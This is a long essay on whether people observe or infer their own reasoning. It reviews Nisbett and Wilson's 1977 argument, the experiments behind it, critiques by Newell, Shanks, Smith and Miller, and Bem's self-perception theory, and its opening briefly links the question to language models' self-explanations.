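# Do People Observe Their Own Reasoning or Infer It? Human Introspection and Machine Self-Explanation

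## What it would mean to observe one's own reasoning

Through introspection, people learn about their own current or very recent mental life in a way that nobody else can. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how much it can reveal. Hardly anyone doubts that a person can tell she has a headache, but cognitive scientists still disagree about whether she can tell how she reached a conclusion or why she made a choice. The same question has recently arisen about language models, the computer programs that generate text, because they produce explanations of their answers on request.

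A woman who has just rented a flat tells a friend that she chose it over the others for the light. She is sincere, but she could have arrived at this answer in several ways. She may have noticed herself weighing the brightness against the rent as she stood in the kitchen, and now remember doing so. Or she may have inferred that light mattered to her from the fact that she turned down two larger, darker flats for a small, bright one. Or she may have applied the common belief that people like light rooms to a flat that happens to be bright. Her answer would be the same in each case, so her friend cannot tell from it how she arrived at it, and it is not obvious that the woman herself can tell either.

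### What a report can be about

It is also unclear what her answer describes. A person speaking about her own mind may be describing a present thought or feeling ("I keep picturing the sun on that kitchen table") or the steps of a process, such as ruling out the ground-floor flats and then comparing rents. She may also be naming the cause of a response, as when she claims that the light made her sign, or stating a standing preference, such as caring more about light than space. "I chose it for the light" could describe a step, a cause or a preference, and evidence that people report one of these well is not evidence that they report the others well.

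A present feeling is the easiest case for observation, because it exists while a person describes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010, substantially revised in 2024), a process is introspective only if it yields judgments about the mind, about only one's own mind, and about what is happening now or has only just finished. A preference for light fits the last condition badly, because it lasts for years, mostly while the person is thinking about something else. She may learn of it from her own conduct, like the person in the encyclopedia's example who knows she likes Thai food because she sometimes drives across town to get it. But philosophers commonly list desires and evaluations among the things people can introspect, so it remains an open question whether she can observe her preference directly.

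Causes are even harder to observe. Saying that the light made her take the flat means, roughly, that she would have been less likely to take it had it been dark, but she never saw it dark. She may accurately remember enjoying the bright kitchen, but the location could already have settled her choice. In *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt (1990) avoids questions about causes. He asks people what they were aware of at a particular moment, not why they had the experience or what in their surroundings produced it, because he wants only what they can report without inferring it.

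### Product and process

Psychologists in the 1960s made a related distinction between the product, which is the thought, feeling or decision that a person becomes aware of, and the process, which is the series of operations that produced it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the paper at the centre of the modern dispute, quotes two of these psychologists. George Miller wrote that what appears spontaneously in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". Ulric Neisser wrote that the processes that encode sensory input "themselves never appear in consciousness, their products do", and he thought the same seemed true of the higher mental processes.

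Miller gives the example of asking someone her mother's maiden name. She thinks of it at once, but if asked how she came up with it, she can usually say only that it just came to her.

Nisbett and Wilson agreed with the general idea but not with the grounds for it. Miller and Neisser had no data on choosing or judging. They generalised from research on perception and memory to blanket claims about higher processes, which Nisbett and Wilson call a substantial leap. Nisbett and Wilson also noticed that the maiden-name question stumps people, yet the same people answer fluently when asked why they like an acquaintance or behaved as they did at a party. Anyone who denies that people observe these processes has to explain where the fluent answers come from.

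An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson's thought he could explain how he recalled his mother's maiden name. He told them he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was also her maiden name. He had mistaken this intermediate result for the process of recall. Nisbett and Wilson replied that his account left open how his uncle's surname had come to him.

People can plausibly observe their own reasoning at some levels of detail but not at others. Suppose someone adds 47 and 38 in her head. She can report that she added 7 and 8, got 15, carried the 1 and ended with 85, but she probably cannot report how she got 15 from 7 and 8. She plausibly observes the order of her conscious steps, but not every operation in the process, such as the retrieval of 15. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) lists the steps of mental arithmetic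 among the events that people experience and can report. Anyone who claims to observe her own reasoning therefore has to say at what level of detail, and also has to show that the steps she reports affected the result. A person may correctly remember picturing sun on the kitchen table before making a decision, even if she would have decided the same way without it.

### Observation, inference and privileged access

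A report of a mental event counts as observation, or direct access, when the event causes the report without any reasoning from behaviour, circumstances or general theory in between. It counts as inference, or self-interpretation, when the person reaches it by reasoning from evidence. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who believes a song is playing in her head. She may hear the song in her head, or she may notice herself humming and conclude that it must be playing there.

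Observation can be wrong under this definition, because if a feeling has to cause a report of itself, that causal process can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the philosopher Crispin Wright's image of a person looking into a kaleidoscope, who can see colours that the others in the room can't but may still get them wrong. Descartes and many philosophers after him held instead that some judgments about one's own mind cannot be false.

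Inference can also use private evidence. The woman with the flat can reason from what she did, as her friend could, but also from things only she has, such as a lift in her mood at the door or a sentence she said to herself on the stairs. Privileged access therefore needs its own definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as being better placed than anyone else to acquire knowledge of one's own mental states. A narrower definition, which is easier to test, is having information about one's own mind that an outsider with the same public evidence lacks. The woman could meet that definition and still be inferring her reasons, though from better evidence than her friend has.

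Nisbett and Wilson doubt that people can observe their own mental processes, but they accept that people have a good deal of private knowledge. A person knows her own history, what she is attending to and her current sensations, and she knows her emotions, evaluations and plans at least better than an observer does. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that knowing so much about the contents of their minds is one reason people mistakenly believe they can observe the processes too.

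### Why a true report does not prove access

Checking whether people's reports are true can't settle whether they observed their own reasoning, because a good theory also yields true reports. Nisbett and Wilson imagine a stranger who walks up to someone, hits him and walks away. When somebody later asks the victim whether he likes the stranger, he says no and correctly gives the reason. He can do this without having observed his dislike forming. He remembers the blow and draws on a causal theory, meaning a prior belief about what usually causes what, to identify it as a very plausible cause of dislike. Any bystander would have named the same cause.

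The same problem arises with experts. Researchers had asked clinical psychologists and stockbrokers how heavily they relied on each piece of evidence, then calculated the actual weights from their judgments. The stated and calculated weights differed substantially, but in almost all the studies they corresponded to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson did not accept this correspondence as a sign that the experts had access to their own reasoning, because they had learned in training how much each factor should count and could probably have given the weights before judging a single case. A fair test would check whether a stockbroker's account of his own weights predicts his judgments any better than his account of his neighbour's weights does.

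Morris and colleagues use an observer comparison to test whether people describe their own thinking more accurately than outsiders who have the same public evidence. People choose between rental homes that differ in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, then say how much each feature mattered to them. Outsiders see the same choices and estimate how much each feature mattered to the chooser. If the outsiders are just as accurate, inference is enough to explain the choosers' accuracy. If the choosers are more accurate, they have information the outsiders lack, though Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it may not come from observing the process. Someone who lives in Manhattan, for example, might reason that she is unusually willing to give up space for location, and arrive at the right weights that way.

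A false report does not prove that a person inferred her reasons rather than observed them. The woman with the flat might have observed her reasoning and forgotten it by the following week, or she might not want to tell her friend that the rent decided it. A false report is stronger evidence against observation when she answers immediately, has no motive to mislead, and still names something that made no difference. The most useful cases are ones where the real cause seems implausible, because observing and inferring should then lead to different answers. Nisbett and Wilson drew on experiments of this kind in 1977.

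### Trained observers and the dispute over imageless thought

The founders of experimental psychology relied on introspection to study questions such as how much two stimuli must differ before a person notices a difference in her experience of them. They did not think introspection was easy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilhelm Wundt reportedly did not trust reports from observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials, and Edward Titchener, a leading American introspectionist, wrote a 1,600-page training manual.

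They faced Auguste Comte's 1830 objection that a thinker cannot divide himself in two so that one half reasons while the other watches. William James proposed looking back on a thought immediately after it ended. Wundt confined introspection to simpler processes such as perception, which he thought introspection left more or less undisturbed, and studied the rest of the mind by other means. His rule would have excluded deliberation over a flat from introspective study.

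Psychologists at Würzburg used introspection to study thinking. Their observers described some states (*Bewusstseinslagen*) that did not seem to be sensations or images. These states set off what *The Problem of the Task*, a paper on phenomenological psychology, calls a fundamental debate over the place of sensory content in thought. Angell, in *Imageless Thought*, described a considerable party of psychologists who held that much thinking goes on without any discernible images. Titchener disagreed, and held that careful observers would find faint sensations or images in it. Both camps thought the question was empirical, but they had only introspective evidence to offer. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, describes the outcome as a standoff of "my introspection against yours".

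The episode is awkward for the view that people observe their own thinking, because both camps asked practised observers about present conscious content, where access seems most reliable. If such people could not agree on whether a thought contained an image, having an experience does not guarantee a correct description of it. However, the disagreement may have been smaller than the standard history suggests. According to the Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006), Hurlburt re-examined the debate and concluded that the introspecting subjects had agreed. He had a stake in the answer, since his own participants describe something similar to imageless thought. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) treats what they describe as a distinct form of thought.

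Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study only stimuli and responses, saw the quarrel as a reason to give up introspection. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, complained that when one psychologist failed to reproduce another's finding, the failure was blamed on the observer's "untrained" introspection, whereas a physicist or a chemist would have blamed the apparatus or the materials. He listed imageless thought among the questions that made him suspect the premises of the whole field. Even Titchener (1912), in *The Schema of Introspection*, had called the term introspection "highly equivocal". Introspective research dwindled in the 1920s and 1930s. Cognitive psychology resumed the study of mental processes in the 1950s, but without introspection, whose return as a legitimate field of inquiry Sackur dates to the early 2000s.

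Watson's complaint is a strong objection to using introspection as a method, since nobody else can check the results, but a much weaker objection to studying it. An experimenter who controls what influenced a choice can compare the chooser's account with the facts.

### Observing, inferring, inventing

People may observe at least some of their own reasoning. If they do, they should describe it more accurately than an outsider who has seen the same behaviour, and they should sometimes name a real cause that common sense would not have suggested.

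Another view is that people infer their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson hold this about the causes of behavior and about mental processes, and the psychologist Daryl Bem had earlier made a similar claim about attitudes in his self-perception theory. If this view is correct, people's explanations should be right exactly where the theory they rely on is right. People may sometimes be more accurate about themselves than an outsider is, but only when they have better evidence.

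A harsher answer is that people invent their explanations. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation without knowing the real cause or realising that one doesn't know it. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, goes further and denies that people have any hidden beliefs or motives to report. If invention is common, people should be able to explain a choice they never made about as readily as one they did.

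There is no sharp line between inferring and inventing. If the woman with the flat applies the common belief about light to herself without checking it against anything she did or felt, she is doing some of both. A single explanation can also mix observing, inferring and inventing. She may observe her pleasure in the bright kitchen, infer from years of renting that she likes light, and invent her reason for signing.

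## The argument that people infer the causes of their behaviour

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their own behaviour by inferring what would plausibly cause it, not by observing the process that produced it. The argument has three premises. First, people often misreport what influenced them, both by missing real influences and by naming things that made no difference. Second, their mistakes match common-sense beliefs about causes. Third, when they name the right cause, they have also inferred it, and are right because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

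If all of this is true, we can explain what people say about their own reasoning without supposing that they observe it. The argument depends mostly on the claim about correct reports. People forget what they have observed, so mistakes alone can't rule out observation. The claim about correct reports also has the least evidence.

### Missing a real influence

Some of the evidence available in 1977 came from a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a laboratory ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords lay around the room, and people easily found solutions such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. After each solution, Maier told them to find another. Most of them could not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum.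 After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords in motion. People typically began building the pendulum within 45 seconds.

When Maier asked how they had got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and then only after persistent questioning. Maier sometimes gave a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before the useful one. Everyone who saw the useless hint first said that it had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt that even the people who correctly named the moving cord had observed its effect. Those people may have picked it because it seemed a likely cause. But people who saw only the moving cord may also have remembered correctly,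 and the useless hint could have misled others who would otherwise have done so.

Nisbett and Wilson thought a single spatial puzzle was too narrow to support their argument, so they ran a series of small studies of everyday judgments. They made sure participants knew about both the influence and their own response, and asked about the connection within minutes or seconds.

In one study, 81 male psychology students memorised pairs of words. The researchers had chosen some pairs to steer the students' answers in a later word-association task. For example, they expected a student who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers on average, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned a pair when explaining an answer.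 They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably had an effect. To check these answers, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio for each target word by dividing the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number who had been influenced. They made the estimate by counting how many more students gave the target answer when they had learned the pair than when they had not. Suppose four students in a group of forty say "Tide" without learning the pair, and eight in a group of the same size say it after learning the pair. The pair has then influenced about four students, so if six report an influence, the ratio is 150%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. This means that for some words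 nobody reported an influence even though there was one, while for others more than twice as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

These figures also give the students' explanations some support. If 10% would have given the target answer anyway, roughly half of those who gave it after learning the pair would have done so without it. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation. Nisbett and Wilson similarly acknowledge that, in their studies generally, the influence they manipulated may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so participants could have been right that something else mattered more. This doesn't explain why the other half also almost never mentioned the pairs.

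The most famous of the studies took place in shops. In what was presented as a consumer survey, researchers asked passers-by which of several articles of clothing was the best quality. One group of 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and another of 52 compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The researchers were testing whether the garments' smell mattered, and found by accident that their position did. People favoured whatever lay furthest to the right, and they preferred the right-most stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers raised it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

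Nisbett and Wilson showed participants a filmed interview in which a college teacher with a European accent answered questions either warmly or in a rigid, intolerant way. Participants then rated how likeable he was, as well as his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both films. Most people who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that these three features had made them like him less. The accent was the same in both films, so it can't explain why one group liked him so much less than the other did, although a particular viewer may well have disliked it from the start.

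### Naming something that made no difference

Participants also named influences that had no measurable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby while washing her. Some students read the original. Others read versions that omitted a description of the baby's messy crib, a physical description of the baby, or both. The cuts had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the excerpt, and their average ratings differed by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the crib passage said it had increased the emotional impact. Two-thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had made a difference, and most of them said it had increased the impact.

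In another study, 90 students watched a short documentary about the Jewish poor in large cities. Some heard a power saw in the hall outside, and some saw the film badly out of focus. Neither distraction detectably changed their ratings of the film. Yet 55% of the students who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Most of the students who watched the blurred film correctly said that the focus had made no difference, although 27% said it had lowered a rating. This was the only case in which Nisbett and Wilson found reasonably good accuracy.

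The crib passage could have increased the impact for some readers and reduced it equally for others, leaving the average unchanged. But if the 86% of readers who said it increased the impact had been right, the average should have risen, unless the rest reacted strongly in the opposite direction. Many of the 86% were probably wrong, though we can't tell which ones from the experiment.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the studies can't show how often people misjudge their motives in daily life. They also admit that most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, while many they expected to have no effect turned out to matter. Their own predictions were therefore no more accurate than the participants' reports. This fits their theory rather well, since psychologists share everyone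 else's common sense about causes.

They also concede that some participants may have said what the experimenter seemed to want. The experimenter had apologised for the noise before asking whether it had affected anyone's ratings, which could have encouraged people to say yes. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also can't show that people could never be accurate. To test that, a researcher would have to interrupt a thought as it happened, warn people to pay attention to it, or coach them in introspection. Nisbett and Wilson claim only that whatever access people have is not enough for them to answer accurately a few seconds or minutes later.

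Wilson and Nisbett published four experiments of this design in 1978 and again found that reports were highly inaccurate in both directions. The four include the shop studies, reported in more detail, so the 1978 paper is not a wholly separate confirmation.

### Whether the tests were fair

A person can fail to report an influence because she was unaware of it, or because the researcher asked her the wrong question. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets out four criteria for telling these apart. A test of awareness should be *reliable*, so that things with no bearing on the behaviour, such as a wish to look sensible, do not affect the answers. It should be *relevant*, covering only information that bears on the behaviour. It should be *immediate*, taking place during the decision if that does not disturb it, and otherwise as soon afterwards as possible.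 It should be *sensitive*, giving people the best conditions for retrieving what they know, for example by showing them the same cues that prompted the behaviour.

Nisbett and Wilson's studies do fairly well on immediacy but less well on reliability, as their own remarks about embarrassment suggest. Newell and Shanks mainly object that the question about the stockings was irrelevant, as Smith and Miller first argued in 1978. This objection depends on a distinction between the distant causes of a decision and the information that triggers it at the time. Newell and Shanks imagine someone who orders spinach because he believes it is healthy, a belief he holds because his mother told him as a child that it was a good source of iron. He may have forgotten her advice, but he knows why he is ordering spinach, and it would be odd to call his choice unconscious.

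Position may also have affected the choice of stockings indirectly. Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in 1978 that the shoppers looked at the items from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the new pair unless it is worse. Because the pairs are identical, she will choose the last one, on the far right. Position then affects her choice only by setting the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks think she would be correct to give quality as her reason and to deny that position influenced her. They compare her to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, since nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

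The comparison explains her choice if Thursday's flat was the best, because she would then have taken it on any day. If all four flats were identical and she followed the shopper's rule, she would have taken whichever she saw last. The shoppers were in this second situation. Comparing the quality of identical stockings always produces a tie, and the habit of preferring the later pair breaks it. A shopper who says she chose her pair for its knit or sheerness leaves out the part of her reasoning that decided the choice, and credits the pair with an advantage it did not have.

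Nobody knows whether the shoppers who compared the pairs of stockings in sequence could have said so, because Nisbett and Wilson did not ask them. They asked why people had chosen a pair and whether its position had mattered. Newell and Shanks point out that evidence of an unconscious influence would require shoppers to deny having compared the pairs in sequence. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson did suggest that shoppers might have a habit of "shopping around", passing over the garments they saw early in favour of those they saw later, which is close to the explanation Newell and Shanks prefer. But the order in which shoppers looked at the pairs does not establish what rule they used to choose. The stocking study is therefore weaker evidence for either side than its fame suggests.

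Other experiments are harder to explain in this way. "Ocean-moon" could have been a distant cause that brought Tide to mind, after which a student chose it because his mother used it. This would fit a student who considered several brands, but not one who named the first brand he thought of and then produced a reason. The teacher experiment is even harder to explain. The viewers' dislike of him was a feeling they had at the time and knew about, and the experimenters asked some of them directly whether it had affected their ratings. Viewers may not have wanted to admit to being unfair, but that would not explain why they blamed his accent for their dislike.

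The decision researcher Robin Hogarth raises a different objection, which Shanks and Newell endorse in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to commentators. A couple having a romantic dinner may deny that the lighting affected their behaviour, while an experimenter who compares many couples under bright and dim lights may find that it did. The couple experienced only one level of lighting, so they lack the evidence to say what it changed. Most participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were in the same position, such as those who heard the power saw and didn't know how they would have rated the film without the noise.

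Nisbett and Wilson could accept this and use it to support their argument. If people can't know what they would have done in the other condition, they have to rely on a theory to answer, and most answered rather than say they didn't know. But Hogarth's point still limits what the mistakes can show, because a person could observe everything that went through her mind during the film and still be wrong about the effect of the saw.

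Peter White, another critic, subtitled his 1980 paper *A Refutation of Nisbett and Wilson and of Bem*. Newell and Shanks cite it among the works that raised serious methodological problems with the original studies. Such problems can remove support for a claim, but refuting it requires showing that people do better on a fair test.

Newell and Shanks describe some tests in which people showed some knowledge of what had influenced their judgements. Harries and colleagues asked general practitioners to make prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, using 13 pieces of information about each one. The researchers then calculated how much weight each doctor had given to each piece of information. Ten months later they showed each doctor 12 bar charts, one of which displayed the doctor's own weights, and asked for the three that looked closest. The doctors included their own chart 48%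 of the time, against 25% expected by chance. In a study by Lagnado and colleagues, people learned to make predictions from several cues and, after every prediction, rated how much they had relied on each cue. Their ratings correlated strongly with the weights implied by their predictions.

These results make it hard to argue that people generally have no idea what influences them, but they don't show how people know. A doctor might recognise his weights because he remembers what he thinks a good doctor should consider. Shanks and Newell acknowledge that people may construct their reports after making a decision, and that even knowledge someone has while deciding may not have caused the decision. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence for unconscious influences, but think that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

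### Why the mistakes follow plausibility

Nisbett and Wilson noticed that participants made similar mistakes about the causes of their behaviour, and that people who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes. Random failures of memory should vary more, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using causal theories.

Nisbett and Wilson describe several sources of causal theories. A culture may supply an explicit rule, as when a driver says that he stopped because the light was changing, or an unspoken assumption, such as that people are pleased when they receive flowers. A theory may also come from personal experience, as when a golfer has noticed that he is grouchy whenever he plays badly. When none of these is available, people look for a cause that resembles the effect. Nisbett and Wilson compare this to the habit, described by the psychologists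 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, of judging how likely someone is to be a librarian by how closely he fits the stereotype.

Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have asked himself why people enjoy parties and come up with an obvious answer. He then needs only to check that his six worst enemies were not there. An outsider could not make that check, so the man has some private evidence, but he has not observed the guests causing his enjoyment.

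Earlier experiments by Nisbett and his colleagues contain many such answers. In 1966 Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first taken an inactive pill that they believed would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach, which are common reactions to shock. The researchers expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. They accepted four times as much current as the others. When an interviewer asked them why they had taken so much, a typical answer was that the participant had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only three of the 12 people interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When they heard the theory, the rest typically found it interesting and thought many people would probably reason that way, but said they had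 not done so themselves.

Storms and Nisbett (1970) gave insomniacs inactive pills. Some believed the pill would make them alert, and reported falling asleep 28% faster than before. Others believed it would relax them, and reported taking 42% longer. The researchers thought that people in the first group blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it, while those in the second concluded that they must be especially troubled to be restless despite a relaxing pill. The insomniacs did not mention any such reasoning. They attributed their better or worse sleep to exams, roommates, girlfriends or the time of the week, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them.

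The account also predicts that people will overlook causes that seem too trivial to affect a judgment of quality, such as the positions of objects or the order in which they saw them. It predicts that they will overlook things that did not happen. If an acquaintance never says anything friendly, someone may sense that she dislikes him but cite some harmless remark as the reason. Finally, it predicts that people will prefer causes that match their effects in size. Storms and Nisbett's insomniacs blamed their sleeplessness on stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and cigarettes before bed.

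Smith and Miller suspect that the theory conveniently protects other theories from contrary evidence. Psychologists had predicted that pills would change people's behaviour by leading them to reinterpret their symptoms. The behaviour changed, but people did not report these reinterpretations when researchers asked about them. They may have been unable to report such thoughts, or they may never have had them, in which case the psychologists were wrong about what the pills did.

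Nisbett and Wilson anticipated this objection. They wrote that even if the psychologists had misdescribed the process, something about the experimental instructions had caused the difference between the groups, and participants did not mention it. This is a good defence of the claim that people miss the causes of their behaviour, but it does not show that the insomniacs reasoned in a way they could not observe, because they may not have reasoned about the pills at all.

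Plausible mistakes also do not show that people *always* start from a theory. Someone who remembers part of her reasoning could use common sense to fill in the rest. Her mistakes would then be plausible because she made them where she relied on common sense instead of memory.

### Whether correct reports have the same source

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are often right about the causes of their behaviour. Their theory predicts this when the real cause comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and when few other causes seem plausible.

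Nisbett and Wilson found support for this in experiments that had set out to show that people learn without awareness. In these experiments, which followed a method Joel Greenspoon published in 1955, a person says whatever words come to mind while the experimenter murmurs "uh huh" or "good" after, say, every plural noun. People begin to produce more plural nouns. Early investigators thought participants were unaware of the connection, but later ones questioned them at length and reported that everyone who had learned was aware of it. This did not surprise Nisbett and Wilson, because the murmur was practically the only thing that happened in the room, and approval is an obvious reason to repeat something. In 1969, Rosenfeld and Baer disguised the arrangement by leading the participant to believe that he himself was the experimenter. Participants then did not report the connection, even under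 extensive questioning.

This is consistent with inference, but observation could produce the same pattern. A connection that is easy to infer is often easy to notice too, and disguising it may make it harder to do either. To support their claim, Nisbett and Wilson need cases in which outsiders explain people's behaviour as accurately as the people themselves do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows reported such a result, but Smith and Miller reanalysed their data and found evidence of introspective access.

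Smith and Miller also complain that the theory is impossible to refute, because a wrong report counts as evidence that people lack access and a right one as a lucky use of a causal theory. Nisbett and Wilson can reply that they propose a test their theory could fail, which compares people's reports about themselves with observers' reports about them. But they weaken the test by explaining away some of the results that would count against them. They say a person may do better than an outsider because she knows how she has reacted in the past, what she was paying attention to, or what she intended. They classify all of this as knowledge of the contents of her mind, not its processes. With enough such allowances, no advantage over outsiders would count as observing a process.

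It therefore matters what counts as a process, and Smith and Miller object that Nisbett and Wilson never define the term. Nisbett and Wilson come closest when they describe cognitive processes as those "mediating the effects of a stimulus on a response". When the psychology professor in Maier's experiment reported an image of monkeys, they allowed that the image might have helped him find the solution, but called it an intermediate result. Any step that a person reports, such as carrying the 1 in a sum, could also be called a result, and the process would then always be whatever the person had left out.

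The best reply is to drop the word "process". Nisbett and Wilson's first conclusion is that people often can't report accurately how particular stimuli affected their judgments, and an experimenter can test this without deciding what counts as a process. After Maier moved the cord, people thought of the pendulum solution, but most did not say that the cord had given them the idea. This narrower conclusion is only about causes, so it leaves open whether people can observe the steps of their own thinking.

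The subtitle of White's second paper, *Knowing More About What We Can Tell* (1988), lists introspective access separately from the accuracy of causal reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, uses a similar distinction to object to the usual reading of the stocking study. It argues that researchers who use the study to discredit introspection have mistaken the psychological causes of a mental process for the process itself. A shopper might accurately describe holding up one pair, comparing its weave with the last and hesitating before she decided, yet not know why this led her to the pair on the right. The article calls this mistake a fallacy of equivocal targets. It also describes a fallacy of equivocal mechanisms, in which researchers treat introspection as if it were reasoning or looking back on a decision.

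The point about targets is persuasive in the case of the stocking study. Nobody can observe in a single choice that people favour the right-hand side of a table, so a shopper who misses this has not necessarily failed to observe her own thoughts. Nisbett and Wilson could still answer that the shoppers made claims about causes when they gave reasons for their choice, and that those reasons could not have been right as stated, because the pairs were identical. If introspection reveals only the steps of a decision, then a person who wants to know why she made it has to infer the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson said.

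The point about mechanisms is less convincing. Nisbett and Wilson's argument depends on separating introspection from reasoning, since they claim that people reason when they believe they are introspecting. Looking back on a process that has only just ended still fits the usual definition of introspection, and people can hardly explain a choice before they have made it. The article is right, though, that forgetting something a minute later does not prove that someone was unaware of it at the time.

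Nisbett and Wilson also had to explain why people don't feel that they are inferring the causes of their behaviour. They suggest that people feel certain about a cause when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few alternatives, whether or not it was the real one. People also rarely find out that they were wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during a terrible week, he can conclude that the stress exhausted him. Researchers could test this account of certainty by checking whether people are more confident about a plausible cause that had no effect than about an implausible one that did.

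### Wilson's later position

Wilson later withdrew the claim that correct reports never come from access. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he divided the causes of behaviour between conscious thought and the "adaptive unconscious", mental processes that assess situations and trigger responses without a person's awareness. When the adaptive unconscious causes a response, people have to infer why they responded as they did, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977. But Wilson now accepted that people have privileged access to the cause when it is conscious thought.

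This position is much easier to defend. On this view, a woman who deliberately crossed the ground-floor flats off her list can know why she did so, even if she doesn't know why she liked one of the remaining kitchens. The position also brings Wilson close to Smith and Miller, who recommended in 1978 that researchers stop asking whether people have access to their mental processes and study when they do. Wilson still disagrees with Newell and Shanks about how common unconscious influences are, since Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence of such influences in decision making.

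To test the weaker claim, researchers need a way to tell which responses conscious thought caused. If their only evidence is that a person explained her response correctly, the theory can again fit any result, because they could attribute every correct explanation to conscious thought and every mistake to the adaptive unconscious. They would need to establish what caused a choice without relying on the person's explanation, and then compare her explanation with an outsider's.

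## Whether people know their own choices better than an outsider could

Bem devised a comparison with outsiders ten years before Nisbett and Wilson published their argument, as part of his self-perception theory. The theory holds that people often learn their own attitudes the way other people learn them, from their behaviour and its circumstances. A man who walks to work every day although a bus stops outside his door may conclude that he likes walking, and his neighbour may conclude the same, but neither will if the buses are on strike.

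Bem and his colleague McConnell wrote in 1970 that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald, 1975). If the man's feet hurt at every step, he doesn't need to think about his habits to know that he dislikes the walk.

Bem used the theory to reinterpret well-known experiments in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students whom the experimenter coerced or paid heavily kept their opinions. Those who had little reason to write the essay, or who believed they had chosen to, usually moved towards the position they had defended. Most psychologists thought these students changed their opinions to relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs without a good reason. Bem thought a student who remembers freely arguing for something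 simply infers that she is in favour of it. An outsider who knows what she wrote, and that nobody made her write it, can infer this too. When Bem described such experiments to outsiders, their estimates of the students' attitudes were similar to the students' own reports.

Bem and McConnell also asked students what they had thought a week earlier, before they wrote their essays. Students in the control group remembered accurately. Those whose opinions had shifted said they had held their new opinion all along, so they had apparently changed their minds without noticing.

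Nisbett and Wilson adopted Bem's general rule that if participants' reports do not differ from outsiders' reports, there is no need to suppose that participants are drawing on "a fount of privileged knowledge". But such agreement does not rule out privileged knowledge, since participants and outsiders can reach the same answer in different ways.

The result may also depend on what the outsiders attend to. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) concluded that outsiders who concentrate on the person refer to that person's motivation, as people attending to themselves do, while those who concentrate on the situation give explanations like those of people attending to their surroundings. An experimenter could therefore make outsiders' explanations match people's own, or differ from them, by directing people's attention, without changing what anyone knows privately.

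### Outsiders who make the same mistakes

Nisbett and Wilson found several matches of the kind Bem had in mind. One came from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who showed that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are more bystanders. They asked participants, sometimes tactfully and sometimes bluntly, whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants always said no. Outsiders given a detailed description of the experiments also said that other people's presence would not affect them or anyone else.

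In the word-pair study, outsiders estimated how likely each pair was to bring its target word to mind. Their estimates correlated positively with the participants' reports, but both the estimates and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' actual effects.

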